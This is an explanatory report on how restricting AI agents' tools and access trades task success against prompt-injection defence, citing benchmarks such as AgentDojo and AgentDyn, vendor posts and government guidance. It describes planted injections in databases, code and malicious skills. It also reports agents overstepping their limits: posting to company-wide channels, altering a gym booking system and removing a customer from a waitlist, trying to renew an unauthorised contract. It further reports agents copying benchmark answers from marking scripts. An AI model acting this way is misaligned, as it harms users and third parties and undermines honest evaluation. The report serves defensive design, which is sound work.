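An agent's success can also depend on how the designer describes its tools. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found that telling the model which fields each tool returns changed the success rate of code by up to 40 percentage points for some agents and made no difference for others.

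### What CaMeL and its successors lose

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a secured version of the same idea. It follows the code-then-execute pattern, and its interpreter tracks where each value came from. Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, chat, banking and travel, which are paired with planted attacks in 949 combinations.

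*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL and several newer defences on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware. The table gives averages over all 15.

| Defence | What limits the agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
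| Progent | A list of permissions that the model writes and updates | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of tool calls planned in advance | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and a checklist of inputs, which a second check can relax | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CapLite | Actions fixed in advance, with targets that the user must have stated | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |
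| CaMeL | A program and rules on where data may go | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |

With CaMeL, the models completed less than half as many tasks as they did without a defence, but much of this drop came from the models' poor programming. For eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, and for one model 68% did. CaMeL's designers tested it mainly on large commercial models, which presumably write better programs, so these results are a poor guide to how much CaMeL would reduce the number of tasks those models complete.

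In CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed, the model commits to every action that changes something before it reads outside text. It doesn't write a program. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target. This stopped every attack, but a CapLite plan can't loop over records or take different steps depending on what it finds. With Gemma-4-12B, CaMeL completed 13.5 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite did. Because Gemma-4-12B nearly always wrote working programs for CaMeL, the difference is a fairly direct measure of what an agent loses when it can't combine steps freely.

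*CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL by checking the program against formal rules before it runs. If the program would break a rule, the model gets an example of the violation and writes a new plan. This could allow some tasks to finish that CaMeL would otherwise stop partway through.

### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo is an easy test for any defence that has the agent plan ahead. One task is to pay the bill in a named file, and the agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it starts. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something.

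In all 60 tasks, which involve shopping, GitHub and daily life, the agent has to follow instructions even though they come from outside text. For example, a shop's checkout page may ask the customer to log in first, or a service may email a one-time code.

In the main test, CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models, which completed between 10% and 60% without a defence. With GPT-4o, the undefended agent completed 53.3%, DRIFT 30.0% and Progent 6.7%. Tool Filter, a defence that selects the tools for a task at the start and removes the rest, completed 8.3%. Li and colleagues explain that it usually removed tools that seemed unnecessary based on the request but were essential later. A designer who writes a fixed list of tools can make the same mistake.

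These results are a worst case, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so defences that recover by asking could not do so. Still, according to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 34 of the 41 defences it reviewed cannot handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads.

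Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, kept much more of its flexibility. It completed 55.0% of the AgentDyn tasks, but about 9% of the attacks on it succeeded.

### Why a program can do more with the same tools

Suppose the accountant wants to find expense claims that don't match any card payment. There are 400 claims and 600 payments, and each record takes about 50 tokens. An agent that calls tools directly must bring all 1,000 records, about 50,000 tokens, into the prompt and compare them by reading. A program can fetch the records, match them by date and amount, and return only the nine unmatched claims, about 450 tokens.

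The program is also less likely to make copying mistakes. A model that copied each claim correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent mistakes, would have only a 67% chance of copying all 400 correctly (0.999⁴⁰⁰). A program copies them exactly, although a bug in its matching rule could cause many errors at once.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* argues that agents use fewer tokens when they call connectors through code than when they call them directly. In its example, a user asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database. With direct calls, the whole transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the agent writes code instead, the program copies the transcript directly from one service to the other. Writing code also lets the agent load only the tool descriptions it needs, which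 Anthropic says cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

This worked example comes from a vendor, Anthropic, which doesn't report whether agents completed more tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that running code requires a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct calls don't need.

Cloudflare, which sells a service for running such code, calls the technique "Code Mode". In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai argue that models write code better than they call tools because they have seen millions of real programs in training but only a small set of artificial tool calls. Cloudflare's software converts each connector's tools into functions, and the model writes a program that calls them. The program runs in an isolate with no internet access and can reach only the connected services, whose access keys stay outside the isolate.

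In a later *Code Mode* post, Carey describes a server that covers Cloudflare's whole programming interface, with more than 2,500 operations. Describing each operation as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens. The server instead has two tools, one for searching the operations and one for running code that uses them, and their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. These figures don't measure success at tasks. WorkOS, another vendor, relays Cloudflare's claim that Code Mode used 81% fewer tokens on a task involving 31 calendar events.

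This technique can undo a restriction without anyone noticing. A reviewer sees only two tools on Carey's server, but one of them can call any operation that the user's login permits, much as the `run_sql` tool could run any query. The limits must therefore be set in the login's permissions, which Cloudflare lets the user choose when connecting. According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), Code Mode is on by default in the portals companies use to manage their connectors, so an administrator should check those permissions or turn Code Mode off.

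### How much of the loss code recovers

Vendors' token counts don't show whether agents get more work done. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested this directly at Microsoft with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used two benchmarks:

- TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with chat, file storage, code hosting and project tracking. It has 174 tasks, for which the team wrote a list of 60 fixed tools.
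- APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, with 20 fixed tools for documents, spreadsheets and mail.

Agents attempted each benchmark in three setups: with the fixed tools alone, with programs that could call only those tools, and with Bash, a common shell that can run any command. The task, basic instructions and stopping rules were the same in all three. The table shows average scores, which include credit for partly finished work.

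| What the agent could use | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs limited to the fixed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

Averaged over the two models, the shell scored 24.6 points higher than the fixed tools on TheAgentCompany and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents. Programs limited to the fixed tools scored only 3.5 points higher than the fixed tools on TheAgentCompany, about a seventh of the shell's gain. On APEX-Agents they scored 1.5 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

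Opus 4.8 used more tokens on TheAgentCompany when its tools were more restricted. It used 945,000 tokens per task with fixed tools, 406,000 with limited programs and 264,000 with the shell.

The CodeAct experiment could not separate these effects because its programs ran in ordinary Python, where they could both combine calls and do things that no tool offered. Mak and colleagues' results suggest that being able to do things no tool offers matters more, at least for current models on office tasks. In another version of their test, agents could save their own scripts for reuse, and some of these scripts did things that none of the fixed tools did, such as reading text from scanned documents. The team could see the tasks when they wrote the 60 tools, and a designer who can't see future requests will probably leave out more of the tools that agents need.

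Part of the shell's lead may come from training rather than from the wider range of actions it allows. AI companies train their models to use Bash, while the limited programs were less familiar to the models and failed more often. On TheAgentCompany, 65% of the calls that ran a program succeeded, compared with 93% of direct tool calls. Better training could narrow this gap without letting agents do more.

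A sandbox can therefore recover much of the loss if the agent may run general code inside it. The shell in APEX-Agents had limits on files and running time, and it still beat the fixed tools. But a sandbox with no route to the office's chat or file storage would lose much of the advantage the shell had on TheAgentCompany. The loss also varies by field. The choice of tools made the most difference in software engineering and the least in corporate law, where the scores were all close.

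### Notion before and after Workers

Notion's Custom Agents, launched in February 2026, handle repeated jobs such as answering common questions or writing status reports. Keenan and Brackett explain in *How we built security into Custom Agents* that a new agent starts with almost no access, and its owner grants permission for particular pages and tools.

In early internal versions, Notion encouraged employees to give agents broad permission to write in Slack, the company's chat service. On several occasions, agents posted to a company-wide channel with hundreds of members. Notion then introduced a narrower permission that lets an agent reply only in the conversation where it was called. Agents lost the ability to post announcements unprompted, which few owners had intended them to do.

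Other limits were mainly an inconvenience. According to AI Directory's summary of a TechCrunch report, customers had created more than a million Custom Agents, but these could not easily use outside data or custom rules. The agents could already use MCP connectors, so the limit was only partial. For example, a support team could have an agent answer questions from Notion pages, but it was harder to have one apply the team's own formula for urgent cases to records in Zendesk, a customer-support system.

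In May, Notion added Workers, which run customers' own code in a sandbox, and a way to import data from services such as Salesforce and Zendesk. Customers who needed these features had waited about three months. Notion hasn't published how many tasks failed in that time, so we can tell what kind of work was missing but not how much. The million agents suggest that a narrow product can still be useful to many people.

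### Measuring the cost in one office

An office can find out what its own restrictions cost by running the same tasks with and without them. The unrestricted runs should use test accounts and fake data, since that agent could do real harm. The comparison takes five steps:

1. **Collect real requests.** These should include requests that came after the designer wrote the list, and work that people still do by hand. The agent's own logs are not enough, because users soon stop asking for things it can't do.
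2. **Change only the restriction.** The model, the instructions and the surrounding software must stay the same. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), one model finished the same task through the same kind of connector with 66,320 tokens in one agent program and 2.4 million in another. A careless comparison could easily mistake such a difference for the cost of a restriction.
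3. **Leave out attacks.** A restriction's cost on ordinary days is easy to miss if every test contains an attack. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo test without attacks, in which a detector's false alarms reduced GPT-4o's success from 69.0% to 41.5%.
4. **Check how the unrestricted agent succeeded.** During development, some of Mak and colleagues' agents used the shell to copy answers from the benchmark's public marking scripts. The team blocked access to these before the final runs. Otherwise the shell would have looked better than it was, and the restriction more costly.
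5. **Sort each lost task by what was missing.** The tester then adds only that item and runs the task again. If it still fails, the item was not the whole cause.

Suppose the office tries 200 tasks. The agent completes 150 without the restriction and 118 with it. A comparison of individual tasks shows that the restriction lost 38 and gained 6. The tester sorts the 38 like this:

| What was missing | Lost tasks | Example | Possible remedy |
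|---|---|---|---|
| An action | 14 | Changing a delivery address | Write a narrow action |
| A connector | 9 | Reading the travel agency's invoices | Review one, or export the data by hand |
| A file | 5 | Last year's expenses, in another folder | Share that folder as read-only |
| A network address | 4 | Looking up exchange rates | Allow one operation at that address |
| Nothing | 6 | The model added up a column wrongly | None; the restriction was not the cause |

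The net loss is 32 tasks, or 16 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, where *b* is the number of tasks lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the number tried. Here it is about 3.1 points, so the true loss is probably between 10 and 22 points. The six gains help check how much of the change is due to chance, since six losses also had nothing to do with the restriction.

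Some remedies aren't worth their risk, so the tester should also record how often each request comes up and how serious the consequences are when it fails. Fourteen missing actions may each block a request that occurs once a year, while a single missing folder may hold up work every Monday.

Tasks that stop to ask a person should be counted separately. Xu and colleagues' test treated every request for confirmation as a failure, and these requests made up 8–12% of CapLite's failures on tasks without an attack. In an office, someone could answer many of them, which would delay the task by a few minutes rather than end it. Blocking an attack can also leave work undone. Yan and colleagues give the example of an invoice with a false account number, where refusing the transfer stops the theft but leaves the real bill unpaid. They suggest comparing the proposed action with an alternative, such as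 paying the right account.

A comparison of this kind doesn't measure delay, so the office has to log it. For each extension, the office can record when someone first asked for it, when a reviewer approved it and how many tasks were waiting. If a connector would serve 12 requests a week and its review takes three weeks, 36 requests are late or done by hand.

### The case for open marketplaces

Some builders prefer to avoid these limits by letting anyone publish extensions and letting users choose. ClawHub, which works this way, nearly quadrupled in size in the first half of February 2026, faster than any team of human reviewers could easily match. Its wide selection is most useful for rare needs. If only 200 dentists use a booking system, a directory's reviewers may never think a connector for it is worth testing, but one of those dentists might write one in a weekend.

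Angela Jiang, one of the leaders of Anthropic's developer platform, argues in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang* that the best form for AI products keeps changing and that Anthropic is not the only company able to find it. She expects good designs to emerge if many people can experiment. She also thinks AI could make it practical to write software for needs that were once too small to pay for. She compares this to electricity, which she says changed so much because everyone could connect to it.

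Lesse and Jiang defend open standards, such as MCP and skills, rather than unreviewed marketplaces, and Anthropic itself runs a curated directory. But Lesse and Jiang's argument still counts against a system in which one company decides what everyone may build.

A company that controls a directory may also favour its own products. Anthropic develops products such as Claude Design, so it could end up reviewing a competitor's connector. Notion built its own Slack integration partly because the integration could have finer permissions than an MCP connector allows. Those permissions are a sound security reason, but they also give Notion's version an advantage, and an outside developer would struggle to tell which motive mattered more.

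There are good replies to the points about breadth and speed. The number of listings is a poor measure of useful choice, since hundreds of ClawHub's skills came from one attacker and many were near-copies. An agent that can write code also needs fewer ready-made skills. Mak and colleagues' agents wrote their own scripts for many small jobs, and adding a library of saved scripts didn't raise their scores above what they achieved with the shell alone. Carey's server can call new Cloudflare operations as soon as the company adds them, without a new extension. Neither approach helps the dentist whose booking system agents have no approved way to access, so the argument from rare needs is the strongest of the four.

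Apple's App Store shows that a gatekeeper can abuse its position. Apple reviews iPhone apps before listing them and also sells its own apps. In 2024 the European Commission fined Apple for stopping music-streaming apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. This restriction did not help keep out malware, so a regulator or a contract could forbid such conduct and leave safety reviews in place.

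Almost anyone can publish on the package registries npm and PyPI, and many people watch what appears there. Researchers reported the skills.sh campaign's PyPI packages within hours, while its malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. This is only one campaign, but it suggests that an open registry is safer when many people inspect new uploads and the operator removes malicious ones quickly.

Companies that use these registries often keep their own list of approved packages, and an office could do the same for an open marketplace of skills. The dentist can publish the booking connector without permission, and each practice decides whether its agents may install it. No single company then controls what can be published, but every practice has to review the connector or find someone it trusts to do so.

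## Choosing restrictions for each task

The schedule agent, the shop's agent and the accountant's agent do different work, so one set of limits would be too loose for some of them and too tight for others. A designer can choose the limits separately for each kind of request by asking five questions:

1. **Can anyone list the steps in advance?** Looking up an order always takes the same steps. Analysing an unfamiliar spreadsheet doesn't.
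2. **Does the agent read text that outsiders can write?** Emails, web pages and customers' messages count, and so do the replies from a connector.
3. **Can it reach private data?** This includes passwords and internal systems.
4. **Can it send anything out?** Changes such as refunds and deletions count too, because an attacker may want those more than data.
5. **Can its user judge a command?** A developer often can, but an accountant usually can't.

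The answer about steps determines what kind of tools the agent needs. The other answers determine whether it is safe to provide them.

| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| The steps are known, and the office can write the tools | Fixed actions |
| The steps are known, but they need an outside service | An approved connector, with its unneeded tools switched off |
| Each request needs a new program | Code in a sandbox, with no network unless the task requires it |
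| The task needs outside text, private data and sending all at once, and nobody can judge what the agent proposes | No deployment |

### When the agent has all three risks

The last row follows Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on the "lethal trifecta". It advises that an agent should have at most two of three properties in a single session: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and sending or changing things. An agent that must have all three should not act without supervision.

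Often the designer can remove one of these properties. Meta gives the example of an email agent that reads messages only from trusted senders, or sends only to trusted recipients. A research agent can browse the web in a sandbox with no saved logins. The properties can also change during a session. For example, an agent might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

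If the task needs all three, a person has to approve the risky actions, and that only helps if the person understands them. When the user can't judge a command, the software may be able to describe its effect in plain words, such as "cancel order 10482532". If nobody can make a sensible decision even then, the office should leave the task to people.

Meta's rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber security and signals intelligence agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user had not approved either change, and the reported events did not involve an attacker.

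OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a useful extra check, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a contract. A payment action that accepts only invoices matched to an existing purchase order would prevent the renewal.

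### The chatbot, the SQL agent and the coding agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, three of which lead to quite different answers:

| Question | Customer-service chatbot | SQL agent | Software-engineering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps known in advance? | Mostly | No | No |
| Reads outsiders' text? | Customers' messages | Any outside text stored in the database | Online documentation and other people's code |
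| Reaches private data? | The customer's orders | Whatever its database account can read | Private code, and any keys within reach |
| Sends or changes things? | Returns, cancellations and links in replies | Yes, if its code has a network or its account can write | Commits, package installs and web requests |
| User can judge a command? | No | Usually not | Often |
| Choice | Fixed actions | Sandboxed code and a read-only account | Sandboxed code that can only propose changes |

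**The chatbot** answers questions about a furniture shop's products and can file returns or cancel orders. One safer design compares each message with a list of approved requests and acts only if the message is close enough in meaning to one of them. This design rejects reasonable requests that nobody thought to list. A looser design refuses only messages that aren't about furniture, but an attacker can get around it by putting a hostile request in the same message as a furniture question.

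The shop may also want a model to write the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the customer's message from the prompt first, so that it can't influence the wording. The reply then can't use details that were only in the message. If a customer asks whether a sofa will fit through an 80 cm door, the reply might include the sofa's width but not whether it will fit.

**The SQL agent** answers questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. It writes a database query, then Python code to analyse or chart the results. In the safer design, code processes the results and the model never reads them, so hostile text in the database can't reach it. This also means the model can't check whether the results answer the question. If the database lists one product under two names and the query finds only one of them, the chart will be wrong and the user has to notice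 the error.

A sandbox around the Python code doesn't stop the agent from showing private data in its answer. An employee who isn't allowed to see salaries could ask for a chart of them. The agent's database account should therefore have no more access than the person asking. Other agents can call this one, and if they read its results, hostile text in the database may reach them instead.

**The software-engineering agent** reads documentation, installs packages and submits code. Confirming each sensitive action is tiring for the developer, who can still miss a well-hidden attack. Judging commands is little help if the harm is in the code. For instance, a hijacked agent can add a line that uses a malicious package without installing it. When the program fails to build, the developer may install the missing package.

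In the strictest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a separate model without tools converts outside documentation into a rigid list of functions. Each function name might have a 30-character limit, which leaves little room for hostile instructions. But the coding agent loses all explanations and examples, so it may not learn that a library's functions work only in a certain order.

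OpenAI describes a less drastic arrangement for an agent that fixes a bug in a private project. The agent can read the code, run approved tests and open a draft change, but it can't merge the change. If the project contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test, the project's rules block both. The agent may still waste time or propose bad code, and someone has to review every draft. This is probably the better choice for most teams, because the agent can still read ordinary documentation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe what their designs lose but don't measure it, so a team would have to test the difference on its own tasks.

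### A support team with 200 kinds of request

Suppose an online shop's support team sorts its requests into 200 kinds, of which 120 fit fixed actions, 50 need a connector and 30 need code. All numbers in this example are invented. The table splits the connectors and the code into separate additions because some expose far more than others.

| Addition | Kinds gained | Requests a month | New files or records exposed | New accounts | New addresses |
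|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions in the order system | 120 | 8,200 | Order records, through those actions only | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel carrier's connector, read-only | 32 | 1,100 | Tracking records | 1 | 1 |
| Manufacturer's connector, for warranty claims | 13 | 150 | Warranty claims | 1 | 1 |
| Shared-drive connector | 5 | 100 | 40,000 files | 1 | 1 |
| Code on files attached to a request, no network | 24 | 400 | The attached files | None | None |
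| Code with the customer database and the open web | 6 | 50 | 300,000 customer records | 1 | Unlimited |

The fixed actions cover 60% of the kinds of request but 82% of all requests, so the team starts with them. The carrier's connector covers another 11% of requests and needs only one read-only account, so adding it is an easy decision.

The manufacturer's connector needs more care because it gives the agent all three of Meta's properties: the agent reads a customer's message, has the customer's details and sends information to another company. The team therefore lets the model supply only an order number and one of 20 fault codes. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the customer and fills in the rest of the claim.

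The shared-drive connector would expose 40,000 files to handle 100 requests a month. The team finds that 90 of those requests, covering four of the five kinds, need only 60 warranty leaflets, so it copies the leaflets into a read-only folder and rejects the connector.

Running code on attached files exposes much less here than the shared-drive connector does. A trade customer might send a spreadsheet of returns and ask for the total. The team runs this work in a separate session that has no access to order actions or accounts, and the result goes only to the customer who sent the file. A malicious spreadsheet can therefore do little beyond making that total wrong.

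The last six kinds involve investigating complaints across all customers and checking them against outside websites. They need outside text, every customer's private data and an open network, and the support staff can't judge the code. The team therefore stops before adding these six kinds.

The agent may now attempt 193 of the 200 kinds of request, which make up 9,940 of the 10,000 monthly requests, though it won't complete them all. Staff handle the other 60, which take 20 minutes each, or 20 hours a month. That is a modest amount of work to keep 300,000 customer records away from the open web. If those requests became much more common, the team could write a fixed report that leaves out customers' names.

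### What government security agencies recommend

Official guidance supports starting small and, taken literally, would stop the support team earlier. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency and one of the six, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest that organisations consider whether a repetitive process could be simplified or dropped before they automate it.

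The agencies also recommend classifying each action by its likely impact, its probability and whether someone can reverse it. By that standard, looking up an order is a good first task. A capped refund to the original card could follow once the lookups have worked well, although a strict reader might rule out refunds because they involve money and customer records. Searching the whole customer database would remain out of bounds. The agencies advise expanding access in phases like this and reducing it again after failures.

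One of their scenarios involves an agent much like the support team's. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to its support-ticket agent, gives the component broad access at start-up and doesn't check its permissions again. An attacker who takes over the component uses the old permissions to reach account functions, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The support team can avoid this by checking permissions on every call and blocking the carrier's connector from the refund system.

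The agencies list many more controls but don't measure how well each works. An office with little time could start with the controls that limit what an agent can reach, since those still help if others fail.

### Running the approval list

The agencies recommend an allowlist of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies. They warn that an outdated list can leave an agent with more access than anyone intended. The support team's entry for the carrier's connector might look like this:

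| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Support manager, with the IT manager as deputy |
| Purpose | Read the status of a parcel |
| Permitted agent | Customer-support agent only |
| Tools switched off | Change address, book collection |
| Reviewed | 1 October 2026, with saved tool descriptions |
| Expires | 31 March 2027 |
| Removal | Switch off the connector, then cancel its token with the carrier |

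The owner should be a named person who is responsible for the connector, because a warning sent to a shared mailbox can easily go unread. The owner should also review each tool in combination with the agent's other tools, as OpenAI advises.

Staff need a quick way to ask for exceptions. OpenAI recommends that when a control blocks a task, operators know which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. A useful request includes the task, the missing permission and the deadline. The owner can then grant that permission for a single task or a few days. A permanent exception should go through the same review as any other entry.

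An agent should have no part in approving exceptions to its own restrictions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and that agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

When an entry expires, the connector should stop working until the owner renews it. A reminder two weeks earlier gives the owner time to check whether anyone still uses it. For urgent removals, OpenAI advises preparing and practising a way to disable a tool immediately. Cancelling the agent's tokens is a separate step from stopping the agent and may not end work already under way.

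### Administrator controls in current products

Administrators can enforce part of the list through the products themselves. Anthropic lets the owners of a company's Claude account choose which connectors staff may use. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes similar controls for ChatGPT. Notion lets workspace owners decide whether staff can add custom MCP servers.

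| Control | Claude Team and Enterprise | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Notion Custom Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an extension available | An owner adds each connector | New plugins and apps are generally off until an administrator enables them | Built-in connections are listed; a workspace owner must enable custom servers |
| Limiting what it can do | Each tool can be always allowed, allowed with approval, or blocked | Administrators can restrict actions in apps that support this | Users can switch off individual tools |
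| Asking the user first | Owners can require it for any tool | App permissions set when ChatGPT asks | On by default for tools that aren't read-only |
| Different limits for different people or agents | By role, on Enterprise plans | By role | By agent, down to single pages |

Claude has a built-in way to request exceptions. Staff can request a connector from its page in the directory, and an owner can approve the request, decline it, or decline it and block further requests. This feature is on by default for Team plans but off for Enterprise plans, so a large company may have to turn it on. If the company's setting for a tool differs from the setting for a person's role, Claude applies the stricter one. Anthropic's guide to these settings doesn't describe expiry dates for approvals, so the office should track those itself.

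According to Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist*, the allowlist is off by default, and staff can install any desktop extension in the registry until an owner turns the allowlist on. Turning it on deletes every desktop extension already installed. It also doesn't stop someone from altering an extension's files after installation. For companies that run Claude Desktop through other providers' platforms, Anthropic offers a setting that rejects extensions not signed by a trusted publisher.

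In ChatGPT, administrators control a plugin and the apps inside it separately. Disabling an app cuts off the service behind it but may leave the plugin's skills in place, so an administrator removing a malicious plugin has to disable the plugin too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* record that since 8 October 2026 administrators have been able to set, for each role, whether a plugin is available, installed or disabled. Separate controls govern what an app can do, so administrators can let a role use an app without allowing every action in it.

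A shared login can weaken these controls. In Claude, a connector normally has the same access as the person using it. But a custom connector that uses one credential for everyone has all of that credential's access, even when the person using it does not.

### Signs that the limits are wrong

When limits are too tight, staff often work outside the approved system. They may install their own extensions, use personal accounts or paste company data into another chatbot. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. An office can look for workarounds by comparing the extensions on its computers with the approval list. It should do this before turning on Claude's desktop allowlist, which deletes unapproved extensions and with them the evidence of what staff needed.

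When someone installs an unapproved extension, the owner should ask what task it was for. The limit may be too tight, but the person may also not have known about the approved list, or may have wanted something unrelated to their work. If five people installed a PDF converter, reviewing one converter for everyone will probably work better than sending five warnings.

Unused permissions suggest that an agent's limits are too loose. If the support agent has 14 permitted actions and its log shows only nine in use over the past three months, the owner should review the other five. Some may be for rare jobs, such as year-end reports, and the owner can switch those on when needed. The owner should remove any that nobody can explain.

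Wildcard domains, such as "*.example.com", are another warning sign because they may include addresses that strangers can rent. The owner can check the network log for the addresses the agent contacts and list only those. The owner needs to check each address before listing it, because the log may include an attacker's address if an attack has already happened.

Sometimes the clearest sign that a permission is too broad is an agent doing something nobody wanted. Notion narrowed its Slack permission after agents posted to a company-wide channel. By the end of that testing period, its staff had more than 3,000 agents, too many for anyone to watch closely. The narrower permission suited most agents, but a few had a good reason to do more. Keenan and Brackett wrote that Notion planned to restore some broader permissions for advanced uses, with an administrator's approval.
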